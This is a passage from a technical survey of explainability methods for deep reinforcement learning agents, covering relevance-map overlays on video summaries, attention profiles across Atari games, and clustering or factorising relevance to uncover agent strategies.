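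Each clip shows the selected state with the ten states before it and the ten after, and lasts just under three seconds. A one-second black screen separates the clips, so a summary of five takes about 18 seconds. The bottom half of the picture is black to stop viewers from judging the agents by the score. To reduce flicker, the program merges each frame with the one before, as it does for the agent's input. This leaves some artefacts, such as red pills that show through blue ghosts.

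The maps come from LRP-argmax, the sparse variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. The program rescales the four maps for each decision together, so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1. If the strongest relevance is 8 in the newest frame and 2 in the oldest, the two peaks become 1 and 0.25. Rescaling each frame separately would make both peaks 1 and hide the difference. However, the video shows only the newest frame's map in full, so viewers see little of this comparison. When the highest relevance lies in an older frame, the displayed map never reaches full brightness, and nothing seems to have mattered much.

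Finally, after blending each decision's map into the next, the program adds the result to the picture's green channel, so the game stays visible underneath.

### Still images

Huber later built an interactive version that shows only the selected states, as still images. Viewers move between the states with buttons and can spend as long as they need on each. Huber designed this version for counterfactual explanations and bar charts of decomposed rewards, which take too long to read in a video, and kept the relevance maps in the videos.

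Relevance maps could also be placed on still images, which would remove some of the difficulties. Each image would carry the map for exactly one decision, with no blending, and there would be room to show the maps for the older frames next to it. But viewers would lose context. Amir and Amir chose clips over single states because one action often means little without what comes before and after. For example, a still of Pac-Man at a junction doesn't show whether he escaped. As a compromise, Huber and colleagues propose starting with the plain video summary and displaying a map only when the viewer asks what the agent is using.

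### Other ways to choose states

The overlay works with any rule for picking states, and HIGHLIGHTS is only one of them. Some methods look for critical states, where it is very important to take a particular action. If the policy gives a probability π(a|s) for each action, its entropy is a natural way to find them:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy is low when the agent puts nearly all the probability on one action. With four actions, it is 1.39 if they are equally likely and about 0.17 if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Low entropy does not show that a mistake would have serious consequences. A well-trained agent may put 0.97 on "forward" in every empty corridor, and the summary would then consist mostly of corridors. Huber and colleagues report that summaries of critical states have helped people decide whether to trust an agent in particular situations.

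Interestingness measures cover more kinds of situation. Sequeira and Gervasio, for example, tested several criteria intended to show an agent's limitations as well as its abilities. People who saw the resulting summaries were better at identifying where the agent spent most of its time and where it needed more training. The second result matters for weak agents, because a summary that shows only what the agent rates as important may miss the places where its training fell short.

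Policy reconstruction aims to find the states from which a viewer could best work out what the agent does in all other states. This requires a model of how people generalise. They may infer the agent's goal and predict its actions from that, which researchers model with inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that recovers a reward function from behaviour. Or they may expect the agent to repeat what it did in similar states, which corresponds to imitation learning. Studies that Huber and colleagues review found that people predict actions better when the summary matches the way they reason, but that the way they reason varies with context. Huber and colleagues used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV partly because it makes no assumptions about how people generalise.

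Agents without Q-values need a substitute for the importance score. Actor-critic agents already output the action probabilities that the entropy measure requires. One could also look for sudden changes in their estimate of the state's value, or train a separate network on recorded play to predict Q-values for the fixed policy. With a simulator, one could try every action in a state, let the agent play on, and compare the returns. This avoids relying on the agent's own estimates but takes a lot of computing. For example, trying nine actions 20 times each in 10,000 states takes 1.8 million playouts. These substitutes would not necessarily select the same states.

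In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) replace the selected clips with a written summary. They trained agents for MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles, using PPO, an algorithm whose agents output action probabilities instead of Q-values. A rule-based program turns each observation and action into a sentence, and a large language model, GPT-4 Turbo, receives the text of 50 episodes and describes the agent's behaviour. Because the output varies, the model writes ten versions. Admoni and colleagues represent each version as a vector and keep the one fifth closest to the average, because the closest versions tend to be too general and the furthest contain details that apply to only a few situations.

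For an agent that had to unlock a door, the summary stated that it turns towards the nearest key or door and usually finishes in 15 to 25 steps. The measured average was 20.25. The summaries largely agreed with those of six reinforcement learning experts. Participants in a user study preferred them to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and identified the agents at least as well with them. This suggests that video summaries are difficult partly because viewers have to find the pattern across clips, whereas the text describes it directly. But the method needs a program that can describe the state accurately in words, which is much easier for a grid world than for an Atari screen.

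Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, describes two additions, summarising long recordings in stages and merging several candidate summaries into one. She also warns that the more abstract and fluent a summary becomes, the harder it is to check whether it is true of the agent. A sentence such as "turns towards the nearest key" can describe the behaviour correctly even if the network is responding to a wall beside the key. Relevance maps could help to check for this. If the key receives almost no relevance in any of the states where the agent turns towards it, there is reason to doubt that the key causes the turn.

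### How the selection affects the maps

Relevance maps on important states may not resemble maps on ordinary ones, so viewers should be able to generalise only cautiously from a summary. HIGHLIGHTS selects clips in which the choice of action mattered, and in Ms. Pac-Man that often means that a ghost was close. Green areas around a ghost in all five clips therefore don't establish that the agent relies on ghosts in general. This is an inference from how the two methods work, since Huber and colleagues compared what people learned from different summaries, not the maps themselves.

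A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose ghosts receive 60% of the relevance in 100 of the 10,000 recorded states, all of them close encounters, and 5% in the remaining 9,900. The average over all the states is then about 5.6%, but a summary drawn from the close encounters would show 60%. The viewer would overestimate the agent's general reliance on ghosts by a factor of about ten, even if every map in the summary were faithful to its own decision. The surrounding clips don't correct this, because the states just before and after a close encounter usually have a ghost nearby as well.

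The selection also depends on the same network as the maps. Q-values contain errors, so a search for the five largest gaps among 10,000 states will tend to find some where the network overestimated the gap. A map of such a state may show why the network made the mistake. This is useful for finding faults, but such states are a poor sample of how the agent normally decides.

Comparisons between agents are also affected, because each agent's summary contains its own important states. The power pill agent's largest gaps probably occur near power pills, and the regular agent's near ghosts it can eat. Their maps would then look different even if both networks responded to every screen in the same way. Finding out whether the agents use different information requires showing both agents' maps on the same screens. In a related suggestion for plain summaries, Amir and Amir propose showing states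 where the two agents would act differently.

Important states are still a reasonable choice, because a person deciding whether to rely on an agent in an emergency needs to know what it responds to in emergencies, and an average over thousands of empty corridors would hide that. The maps become misleading when viewers take them as typical. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each state is, so that they don't give single events too much weight, and the same label would help with maps. The summary could also include a few randomly chosen clips. LRP takes little enough computation to produce a map for every recorded step, so one can also measure how far the maps in the summary differ from the rest.

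## Averaging relevance maps into a profile of the whole agent

An average over many states might show how much an agent relies on ghosts in general, which five clips can't. Averaging the maps pixel by pixel works badly, because objects change position. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with photographs of ships. The individual maps mark a wheelhouse, some sails or a bow, but the average mostly marks the centre of the image. In Ms. Pac-Man, where Pac-Man and the ghosts can be anywhere, the average would spread the relevance along the corridors.

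Researchers therefore label the objects first, add up the relevance inside each one, and average these sums over many states. The result is an attention profile, for example 50% on the ball, 30% on the paddle and 20% on the bricks. Agents that receive a short list of named measurements don't need the labelling step, because each input already has a meaning. Saulières describes studies that do this with SHAP, a family of methods for approximating Shapley values. The researchers compute these values for every state in one or more episodes, and in a study of machine control, they plot each feature's values as a curve over time.

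### Breakout and human gaze

The first comparisons of this kind were made by eye. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues saved several versions of each agent during training and compared their maps. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Maps from early in training were unfocused, but later ones marked the upper left corner, where the agent could dig a tunnel through the wall. A ball that gets through bounces around above the wall and scores quickly without help from the paddle.

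Lapuschkin and colleagues measured this development. They trained a DQN on Breakout six times and saved 200 snapshots of each network. They then took 500 frames from an early phase of a trained network's game and 500 from a late phase, and used the same frames for every snapshot. This allowed them to check whether a half-trained network responds to a tunnel that it could not yet dig itself. For each object, they calculated the relative relevance:

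r = (relevance on object / relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object)

If the ball covers 0.5% of the frame and receives 2% of the relevance, r is 4, so its pixels are four times as relevant as the average pixel. During training, relevance rose first on the ball, before the networks could play even at a basic level, and then on the paddle a few snapshots later. The networks began to dig tunnels after about 40 snapshots, and relevance on the tunnel area grew until about snapshot 80.

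Changing the network or its training also changed the curves. A smaller network, with one layer after the convolutional layers instead of two, quickly came to rely on the ball and paddle but never on the tunnel, and it missed about one ball in four. Lapuschkin and colleagues also varied the size of the replay memory, a store of past game situations that a DQN trains on. With the largest memory, the shift to the tunnel came later and more abruptly, and the tunnel ended up with more relevance. They attribute the delay to the many early, poorly played games that stay in a large memory.

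The tunnel measurement depends on the LRP rule for the lowest layer. A tunnel consists of removed bricks, so its pixels are black and have the value zero, and the z⁺ rule assigns them no relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a rule that distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores pixel brightness. When they repeated the measurement on the same networks with gradient maps, the tunnel received no relevance at any point in training, so those maps would not have revealed the change in strategy.

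In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used human gaze as a reference instead of labelled objects. They trained agents with the PPO algorithm on six Atari games and made relevance maps by blurring patches of the screen. Because the agents often reached screens that expert players never did, they also trained a separate network to predict where the experts would look. Averaged over the games, with 100 screens from each, the correlation between the two kinds of map was 0.170 before the agents were trained and 0.320 afterwards. This is still far from perfect agreement, but the gaze predictor's own correlation with real gaze was only 0.562.

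Agents whose maps more closely resembled human maps also tended to score higher. During training, the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.813. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. As a control, Guo and colleagues compared the agents' maps with a map of everything that moved on the screen, and this similarity correlated with score at 0.404.

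They also varied the discount γ. The maps for Breakout centred on the ball when γ was 0.9, but on the display of remaining lives, which matters only much later, when it was 0.9999. The maps were most like human gaze at 0.9. The choice of γ is easy to overlook, but it can change an agent's average map.

A separate set of frames, taken just before an agent lost a life, showed differences that the overall average hides. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, the maps in these frames were less like human gaze than usual, and in one example the agent's map did not highlight an enemy that was in the predicted human gaze. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more like human gaze than usual. Guo and colleagues conclude that the Montezuma agents failed to recognise the important objects, while the Ms. Pac-Man agents recognised them but still made the wrong move. But a ghost right next to Pac-Man probably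 attracts both gaze and relevance, so the similarity could rise in these frames whatever caused the mistake. The researchers recommend using relevance maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by altering the game.

### The attention profile

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the object-based measurement into a more general method and combined it with tests of behaviour. Beylier and colleagues published the work in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026. They define the profile value h of an object o as:

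h(o) = (1 / |X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · R(o←k, x)

R(o←k, x) = Σₚ R(p←k, x)

X is a fixed set of |X| = 50 inputs. For each input x, LRP passes the network's output back to the last hidden layer, where neuron k receives the relevance Rₖ(x). The sum over k covers only the smallest group of neurons that together hold at least 90% of the relevance in this layer, which reduces noise and saves time. LRP then starts again from each of these neurons with a relevance of 1 and passes that relevance back to the input. R(p←k, x) is the part that reaches pixel p, and the second formula adds up these parts over all the object's pixels. If the sum over k covered every neuron, the result would equal the sum of an ordinary LRP map.

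Suppose two neurons have relevances of 6 and 3 out of a total of 10. The ball receives half of the first neuron's relevance and a tenth of the second's, so its relevance for this input is 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1, or 3.3. If the paddle receives 1.5, the bricks 1.2 and the background the rest, the ball has 3.3 of the 6 units of relevance on labelled objects, or 55%.

The formula gives amounts, and dividing them by a total turns them into shares like this 55%. If the amounts are averaged across states before dividing, a state with a Q-value of 50 counts 50 times as much as a state with a Q-value of 1. Dividing within each state first, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, gives every state the same weight.

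The 50 inputs come from recordings of ten untrained and ten trained agents, all using the actor-critic algorithm A2C. Beylier and colleagues accepted an input only if every labelled object was present and none overlapped. For the Atari games, they read the positions of moving objects from the console's memory. Using the same inputs for every agent ensures that differences between two profiles come from the networks and not from the screens each agent reached. However, it also means testing agents trained with other algorithms on screens from A2C games. In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues repeated the analysis with new inputs collected at each measurement. The final profiles were similar, although some intermediate values for the DQN agents differed.

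### Four algorithms on four games

In their first experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four games: Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Two of the algorithms, A2C and PPO, learn action probabilities directly. The other two are DQN and QR-DQN, a variant that estimates the range of possible returns instead of only the average. All the networks had the same layers up to the output.

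In Breakout, the agents' profiles developed similarly at first, with relevance moving from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle before scores improved noticeably. Later, the share of relevance on the bricks rose again to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% for A2C and PPO. The final scores did not follow the same split. QR-DQN ended up with about 400 points, like A2C and PPO, while DQN levelled off at about 200.

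Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in the agents' average reward:

Δr = (reward with new colours − normal reward) / normal reward

A fall from 400 points to 20 gives a Δr of −0.95. Δr approached −1 during training for DQN and QR-DQN, so these agents failed almost completely. A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had no measurable effect on any algorithm. The profile had therefore identified which agents would fail and which change would cause the failure, neither of which was apparent from the scores.

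To compare whole profiles, they used a test called ANOSIM. It measures the distance between every pair of profiles, ranks all the distances and calculates:

R = (average rank between groups − average rank within groups) / (N / 2)

N is the number of pairs, which is 780 for 40 agents. R is close to 0 if agents trained with the same algorithm are no more alike than other agents, and it is 1 if every pair from the same algorithm is closer than every pair from different algorithms. R was 0.80 for Pong, 0.88 for Space Invaders, 0.90 for Breakout and 0.93 for Ms. Pac-Man. In each game p was 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 random reshufflings. Because the test uses only ranks, a high R shows that the groups are consistently separate but not that they are far apart.

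It is less clear why the algorithms differ. The agents also had different settings. For example, γ was 0.98 for PPO and 0.99 for the others where Beylier and colleagues list it, and Guo and colleagues had shown that γ affects the maps. Another difference is that a Q-value also reflects how many points are still available, and the remaining bricks are good evidence of that number. A2C and PPO agents estimate it in a separate output. Some of the relevance on the bricks may therefore have little to do with where to move the paddle. This can't be the whole explanation, because recolouring the bricks ruined the DQN agents' play.

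Beylier and colleagues suspected that the cause was the replay memory, which DQN and QR-DQN have and the other two algorithms lack. They trained agents with memories of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 situations. Increasing the size raised the share of relevance on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%. Among DQN agents with similar scores, those with small memories also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so something else must contribute to its sensitivity. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were only three agents per setting, but this is still the study's best evidence for a specific cause, because changing this one setting changed both the profile and the behaviour.

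### A second ball in Pong

In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. Beylier and colleagues programmed their own versions to control the rewards. The basic version has one ball, and the agent gains a point for getting it past the opponent and loses one for missing it. A second version adds another ball that has no effect on the reward. In a third, the agent also gains a point whenever it hits the second ball and loses one whenever it misses.

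The profiles of A2C agents developed in the same order in all three versions. Relevance was first on the score displays, then on the ball or balls, then on the opponent's paddle. It moved to the agent's own paddle last, at about the time the agent's play improved. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier et al., 2024) had already found phases that were consistent across versions of the game.

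At the end of training, agents had more relevance on the first ball if only that ball earned points, and more on the second if both did. An ANOSIM test comparing 50 agents from each of the two-ball versions gave an R of 0.97 and a p of 0.01. The researchers then put 20 agents from each version through 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. On average, the agents went more often for the ball with the larger share of relevance. Agents trained with the worthless second ball still had some relevance on it and went for it in some trials. New agents trained with the ball colours swapped showed the same pattern.

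The two-ball versions differ in both the second ball's reward and its movement. The ball bounces off the opponent's paddle when it is worthless but passes through it when it earns points. Beylier and colleagues attribute the difference in the profiles to the reward, but the movement might account for part of it. A version that changed only the reward would show whether it does.

The opponent's paddle is also hard to interpret. In these games the opponent always moves to the same height as the first ball, so its paddle also shows the ball's height. An agent could use the paddle as a substitute for the ball without considering what the opponent might do. When two objects carry the same information, their shares depend on which one the network uses and on how the map method divides relevance between them.

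### Vision and body sense in a simulated arm

The third experiment used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles and five joints. PPO agents received camera images and proprioception (information about the arm's position and movement). Relevance can be added up for each of these inputs, just as it can for objects. In one task, the agent had to use a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Early in training, when most of the reward came from reaching for the joystick, proprioception's share of the relevance grew. Vision's share grew later, when the reward depended on getting the car into the target area.

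In the other task, a screen showed a colour and the agent had four seconds to press the button of that colour. Here proprioception had the larger share of the relevance. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, since an agent can reach a fixed button by moving its arm to a familiar position. To test this, they trained ten agents with fixed buttons and ten with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. After 50 million steps, relevance on the buttons was significantly higher for the agents with moving buttons (p = 0.009), a large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations.

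This fits their explanation, but the two groups also differed in skill. The agents with fixed buttons had mastered their task, scoring 76.4 on average, while those with moving buttons largely had not, scoring −4.5. When the researchers repeated the comparison with gradient maps, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones. If the agents kept reaching for the old positions, memorisation would be the obvious explanation.

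### Size, labels and the choice of map

Adding up the relevance inside each object favours large objects. Suppose the bricks cover 600 pixels and have 60% of the relevance, while the ball covers four pixels and has 20%. The bricks have three times the ball's share, but the ball's pixels are on average 50 times as relevant as the bricks' pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues' formula corrects for area, unlike the attention profile. However, this correction can make a tiny object look important when it has little effect on the output.

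To test the effect of size in Pong, Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball and left the paddles unchanged. The ball's share was substantially larger even before training, when the network had not yet learned a strategy that could explain the increase. During training, the paddles' share fell, whereas in the normal game it rose slightly, and the agents learned faster, so the larger ball probably changed their strategy as well. Beylier and colleagues say they can't fully separate this change in strategy from the direct effect of size. Changing only the ball's speed is a cleaner test because every object looks the same as before. With a faster ball, the agent's own paddle ended up with a larger share than the opponent's.

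The difference in size between the bricks and the ball seriously weakens the claim that an agent relies more on the bricks than on the ball. It matters much less for the claim that DQN relies more on the bricks than PPO does, because both networks received the same frames. Comparisons between agents are therefore more convincing than the ranking of objects within a single profile.

The labels limit what a profile can show. For Ms. Pac-Man, the labelled objects were Pac-Man, the ghosts, the remaining lives, the fruit and the score. The list leaves out the pills and power pills, so the profile could not show that an agent relied only on power pills. Every input had to contain all the labelled objects, so all 50 screens must have had fruit on them, although fruit appears only some of the time. Beylier and colleagues also note that labels for objects can obscure relations, such as the distance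 between Pac-Man and a ghost or the speed at which the ghost is approaching.

An experiment with a single trained agent tested how much the labels matter by describing the car-parking scene at four levels of detail, from four objects to every geometric shape in the simulation, and then adding deliberate mistakes. Profiles with few objects changed most when a label was missing. The most detailed profile was more sensitive to swapped labels, and may have been too detailed for the resolution of the maps.

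The relevance shares also depend on the method used to make the maps. Beylier and colleagues repeated the Atari and Pong experiments with gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of the input), and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. With all three, they again found that DQN and QR-DQN rely heavily on the bricks and that the preferred ball depends on the version of Pong. But for A2C and PPO, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more relevance than the other methods did, possibly because its blurry maps spread relevance from the ball and the score display into the bricks.

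In the Pong games, the three alternatives to LRP placed more than 60% of the relevance on the background, while LRP placed most of it on the objects. Beylier and colleagues give this as a reason for using LRP. It makes the profiles easier to read, but a map can be concentrated on objects without being faithful to the network. Agreement between methods is better evidence of faithfulness, although the methods could still share an error. They also don't always agree, as the tunnel in Breakout shows.

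None of these checks can replace an intervention. If agents with a high share of relevance on the bricks also behave differently, the bricks may be the reason, or something else in training may have caused both the share and the behaviour. The recolouring test addresses this by changing the bricks for agents that are already trained, a kind of follow-up that Atrey and colleagues found to be rare. It does not show what the DQN agents used the bricks for. They might have been aiming at particular gaps, or the unfamiliar colours might have disrupted how they processed everything nearby, including the ball.

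### What the average hides

Even a perfectly faithful profile can describe a state that never occurs. Suppose a Breakout agent has the following shares in two frames:

| | Ball | Paddle | Bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Frame 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

In the first frame the agent may be trying to catch the ball, and in the second it may be aiming at the bricks. The average suggests that the agent always divides its relevance fairly evenly, with slightly more on the bricks, which is wrong for both frames. An agent that did have shares of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.45 in every frame would have the same profile.

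Real agents do switch in this way. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that plays Video Pinball by nudging the table instead of using the flippers. At first the relevance is on the ball, on a pipe at the top right that gives an extra ball after four passes, and on the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. After the fourth pass, the icons lose their relevance and the focus moves to another pipe at the top left. An average over the whole game would give moderate shares to both pipes and the icons, but would lose the order of events.

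Averaging also hides brief peaks in relevance. In Breakout, the paddle receives strong relevance only when the ball is falling and already close, so its average share is low even though the game depends on what happens then.

Reporting the spread between states would at least show the reader how much relevance varies around the average. The error bars in Beylier and colleagues' Pong profiles show the spread between agents instead. Small bars mean that the agents have similar averages, but each agent's relevance could still vary widely from state to state. Another option is to keep the time axis, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. They added up the relevance in each row of pixels and placed the resulting columns side by side, one for each frame, so that the ball's path appears as a zigzag. Underneath, they plotted a measure of state importance, the difference between the highest and lowest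 Q-values divided by the highest. For a fully trained network, it was close to zero except when a falling ball reached the height at which the paddle had to act.

The same measure could give separate profiles for important and unimportant states. In Breakout, this would probably make the paddle more prominent. But someone would have to decide beforehand which situations to separate, and averaging would still hide a strategy that cuts across them.

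## Grouping relevance maps to find distinct strategies

Researchers can use a clustering algorithm to look for such strategies without naming the situations in advance. The algorithm groups similar decisions, and the researchers then examine each group separately. In the Breakout example, frames in which the agent follows the ball would form one group and frames in which it aims at the bricks would form another, so the two strategies would not be averaged together. The groups depend on what the algorithm compares, which can be whole relevance maps, the activity of the network's neurons, or scores for named inputs.

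### Clustering the maps themselves

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which starts with one LRP map per decision. It shrinks each map, for instance to a grid of 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the relevance in each cell. It then links each map to the k maps most similar to it. The researchers set k to the logarithm of the number of maps, which is about seven for 1,000 maps. From these links the algorithm builds a matrix:

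L = D − W

W has a 1 for every pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair, and D lists how many links each map has. The eigenvalues of L, which are numbers computed from the matrix, show how many groups there are, because one eigenvalue is zero for each group that has no links to the rest.

Suppose there are four maps, A to D, and the only links are between A and B and between C and D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each separate group. If B and C are also linked, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump from 0.59 to 2 still suggests two loosely connected groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such a jump, called the eigengap, to decide which collections of maps to examine more closely. The algorithm then assigns the maps to groups, for example with k-means, which places each point with the nearest of k centres, moves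 each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

The researchers first tried grouping relevance maps on image classifiers. One classifier recognised horses almost as well as a deep network, with an average precision of 80.5% against 81.6%. But its maps fell into four groups, which highlighted a horse and rider, the hurdles at a riding event, a copyright tag in upright photographs, and the same tag in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier detected a horse.

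Clustering also revealed a fault in the deep network that inspecting its maps by hand had not. The network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the plain strips that the software adds above and below a wide photograph to make it square. Filling these strips with random noise lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", which confirmed the finding.

The researchers also clustered maps from agents playing Breakout and Video Pinball, using one recording of about 95 seconds per game. The Breakout maps formed two or three groups. The largest covers the early game, when the wall is mostly intact, and a smaller one covers the end, when the agent has dug its tunnel and the ball is above the wall. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already seen these phases and expected the clustering to find them, so this result is weaker evidence for the method than the aeroplane result.

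The groups in a single recording will also tend to be stretches of time, because consecutive frames look alike. The raw frames formed many small groups of this kind, while the maps formed fewer and larger ones, apparently because they leave out changes that don't matter to the agent. We can't tell from one game whether the last group is a strategy or just the end of that game. With several games, we could check whether the group reappears whenever the agent has a tunnel.

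Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the Pinball agent's habit of nudging the table by looking at individual relevance maps, not by clustering them. The relevance was on a few high-scoring targets and not on the flippers, so they watched those games and saw the agent nudging the table, never hard enough to trigger the game's tilt penalty. The same nudging would probably have ended the game on a real pinball machine. When they clustered the maps afterwards, they found three main groups. One covers roughly the first 30% of the recording, when the agent is aiming for the top right pipe. They describe the prize for four passes as a score multiplier in the main text and as an extra ball in the appendix.

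### Clustering the network's activity

Relevance maps can also help interpret groups formed without them. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, grouped states by the activity of a DQN's last hidden layer. For each of three Atari games, they recorded 120,000 states and the values of the layer's 512 neurons in each state. They reduced the 512 values to 50 with a standard compression method and then used t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar points close together on a plane. They coloured the plot by features such as the ball's position or the agent's estimate of future reward, and marked clusters by hand. Clicking on a point showed that state's screen and gradient map, so the plot provided a global explanation and the gradient maps provided local ones.

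In Breakout, three of the clusters contain states in which the agent is digging a tunnel on the left. They differ in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent enters these clusters, it stays in them until the tunnel is finished, then moves to others in which the ball is above or below the wall. One cluster comes from a bug that lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The agent's estimates there are as high as for a finished tunnel, although the screen still shows bricks in the way.

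The combination was most useful for Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers before the oxygen runs out. The player loses a life by surfacing without a diver. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. States with a diver on board formed their own clusters, so the network distinguished them from other states. But the estimated reward was no higher in these clusters, and the agent never collected more than two divers. In one state, the gradient map marked a diver in the water while the agent was shooting at it. In another, the map did not mark the diver. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the agent had not understood what divers are for and sometimes treated them as enemies. The clusters and the behaviour support the first claim well, but the second rests on a few selected maps. A gradient map can show that the diver's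 pixels affected the output, but not that the network classed the diver as an enemy.

Zahavy and colleagues also automated the clustering. They used a version of k-means that compares a short run of consecutive states with each cluster's centre, so that a state usually lands in the same cluster as the states just before and after it. They then counted how often the agent moved from each cluster to each other one. To test the clusters, they built one model of these moves from the best games and one from the worst, and stopped a new game once its moves looked more like those in the worst games. Games that were never stopped scored above the average for all games by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The clusters therefore contain information about when the agent is in trouble. However, the test only sorted games into better and worse, and nobody took over the stopped games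 to see if they could be saved.

The clustering did not use the gradient maps, so states in the same cluster may not have similar maps. The agent could produce the same internal activity in response to different parts of the screen. Someone who treats one map from each cluster as typical is therefore still choosing examples arbitrarily.

### Splitting each map into shared features

A decision can also have several reasons, and assigning it to one group loses some of them. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, instead divided the relevance in every state among the same few features. Their agent, trained with PPO, plays CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin. The game generates each level at random. The coin is the only reward, so the network's value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level,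 with a small discount for the time it takes.

The method works on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, each responding to some visual pattern at every position on the screen. It first calculates how much each channel at each position contributes to the value estimate, using integrated gradients:

R = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

Here a is the layer's activity and F is the part of the network from this layer to the value estimate. The formula averages the gradient as the activity rises from zero to its actual level, then multiplies the result by the activity. The scores add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the estimate for this screen and the estimate with the whole layer set to zero. A score is positive if that part of the activity raises the estimate and negative if it lowers it.

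The researchers collected these scores from a few thousand screens in a table M, with one row per position on each screen and one column per channel. They separated the positive and negative scores into different rows so that the table contained no negative numbers, and then applied non-negative matrix factorisation:

M ≈ UH

Each row of H defines a feature as a mixture of channels, and U gives the strength of each feature at each position. Hilton and colleagues also tried factoring the layer's activity, but factoring the relevance scores picked out more important features, because a channel can be very active without affecting the output. They looked at the pieces of screen that activated each feature most and gave it a label, such as "coin" or "enemy moving left". The finished display shows a whole game with a separate colour for each feature, so a viewer can see what mattered in one frame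 and recognise the same feature in any other frame.

The agent fails about one level in 200, and the display helped explain some of these failures. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The network has no memory, so it stopped taking the buzzsaw into account, and the agent drifted too far right in mid-air to avoid it when it reappeared. The researchers also searched for moments when the outcome differed sharply from the agent's estimate. At one such moment, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the agent's crouching figure activated the buzzsaw feature. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the display can explain a failure.

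Hilton and colleagues tested their labels by editing the network. If v is the direction of a feature in the layer's 32 channels, multiplying the activity by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes that feature and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. They built this step into the next layer's weights and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels it failed, by what it collided with.

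| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mostly caused the failures expected from its label, which is much stronger evidence for the labels than their plausibility. Collisions with enemies moving right also increased after the second edit, possibly because enemies can turn round.

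The same experiment also shows that the display was incomplete, so the agent may have detected a buzzsaw even if the display showed no colour on it. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them. Removing the feature produced only about 39% of the increase in failures caused by invisible buzzsaws, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Repeating the edit raised this to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered.

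The sign of a score can also mislead. Some buzzsaws had positive relevance at one position and negative relevance right beside it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens when objects tend to appear together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If the end of the level should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate, but the second gives the wall a negative score, as if it were a bad sign.

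It is also unclear how well the method would work for other games. When the researchers trained agents on only 100 levels, they judged about 20% of the features to be interpretable on average, compared with about 84% for agents trained on 100,000. They suggest that varied training leads to interpretable features, but call this idea highly unproven. If it is right, an agent that always plays the same few mazes could be a poor candidate for the method.

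### Clustering the support for an action

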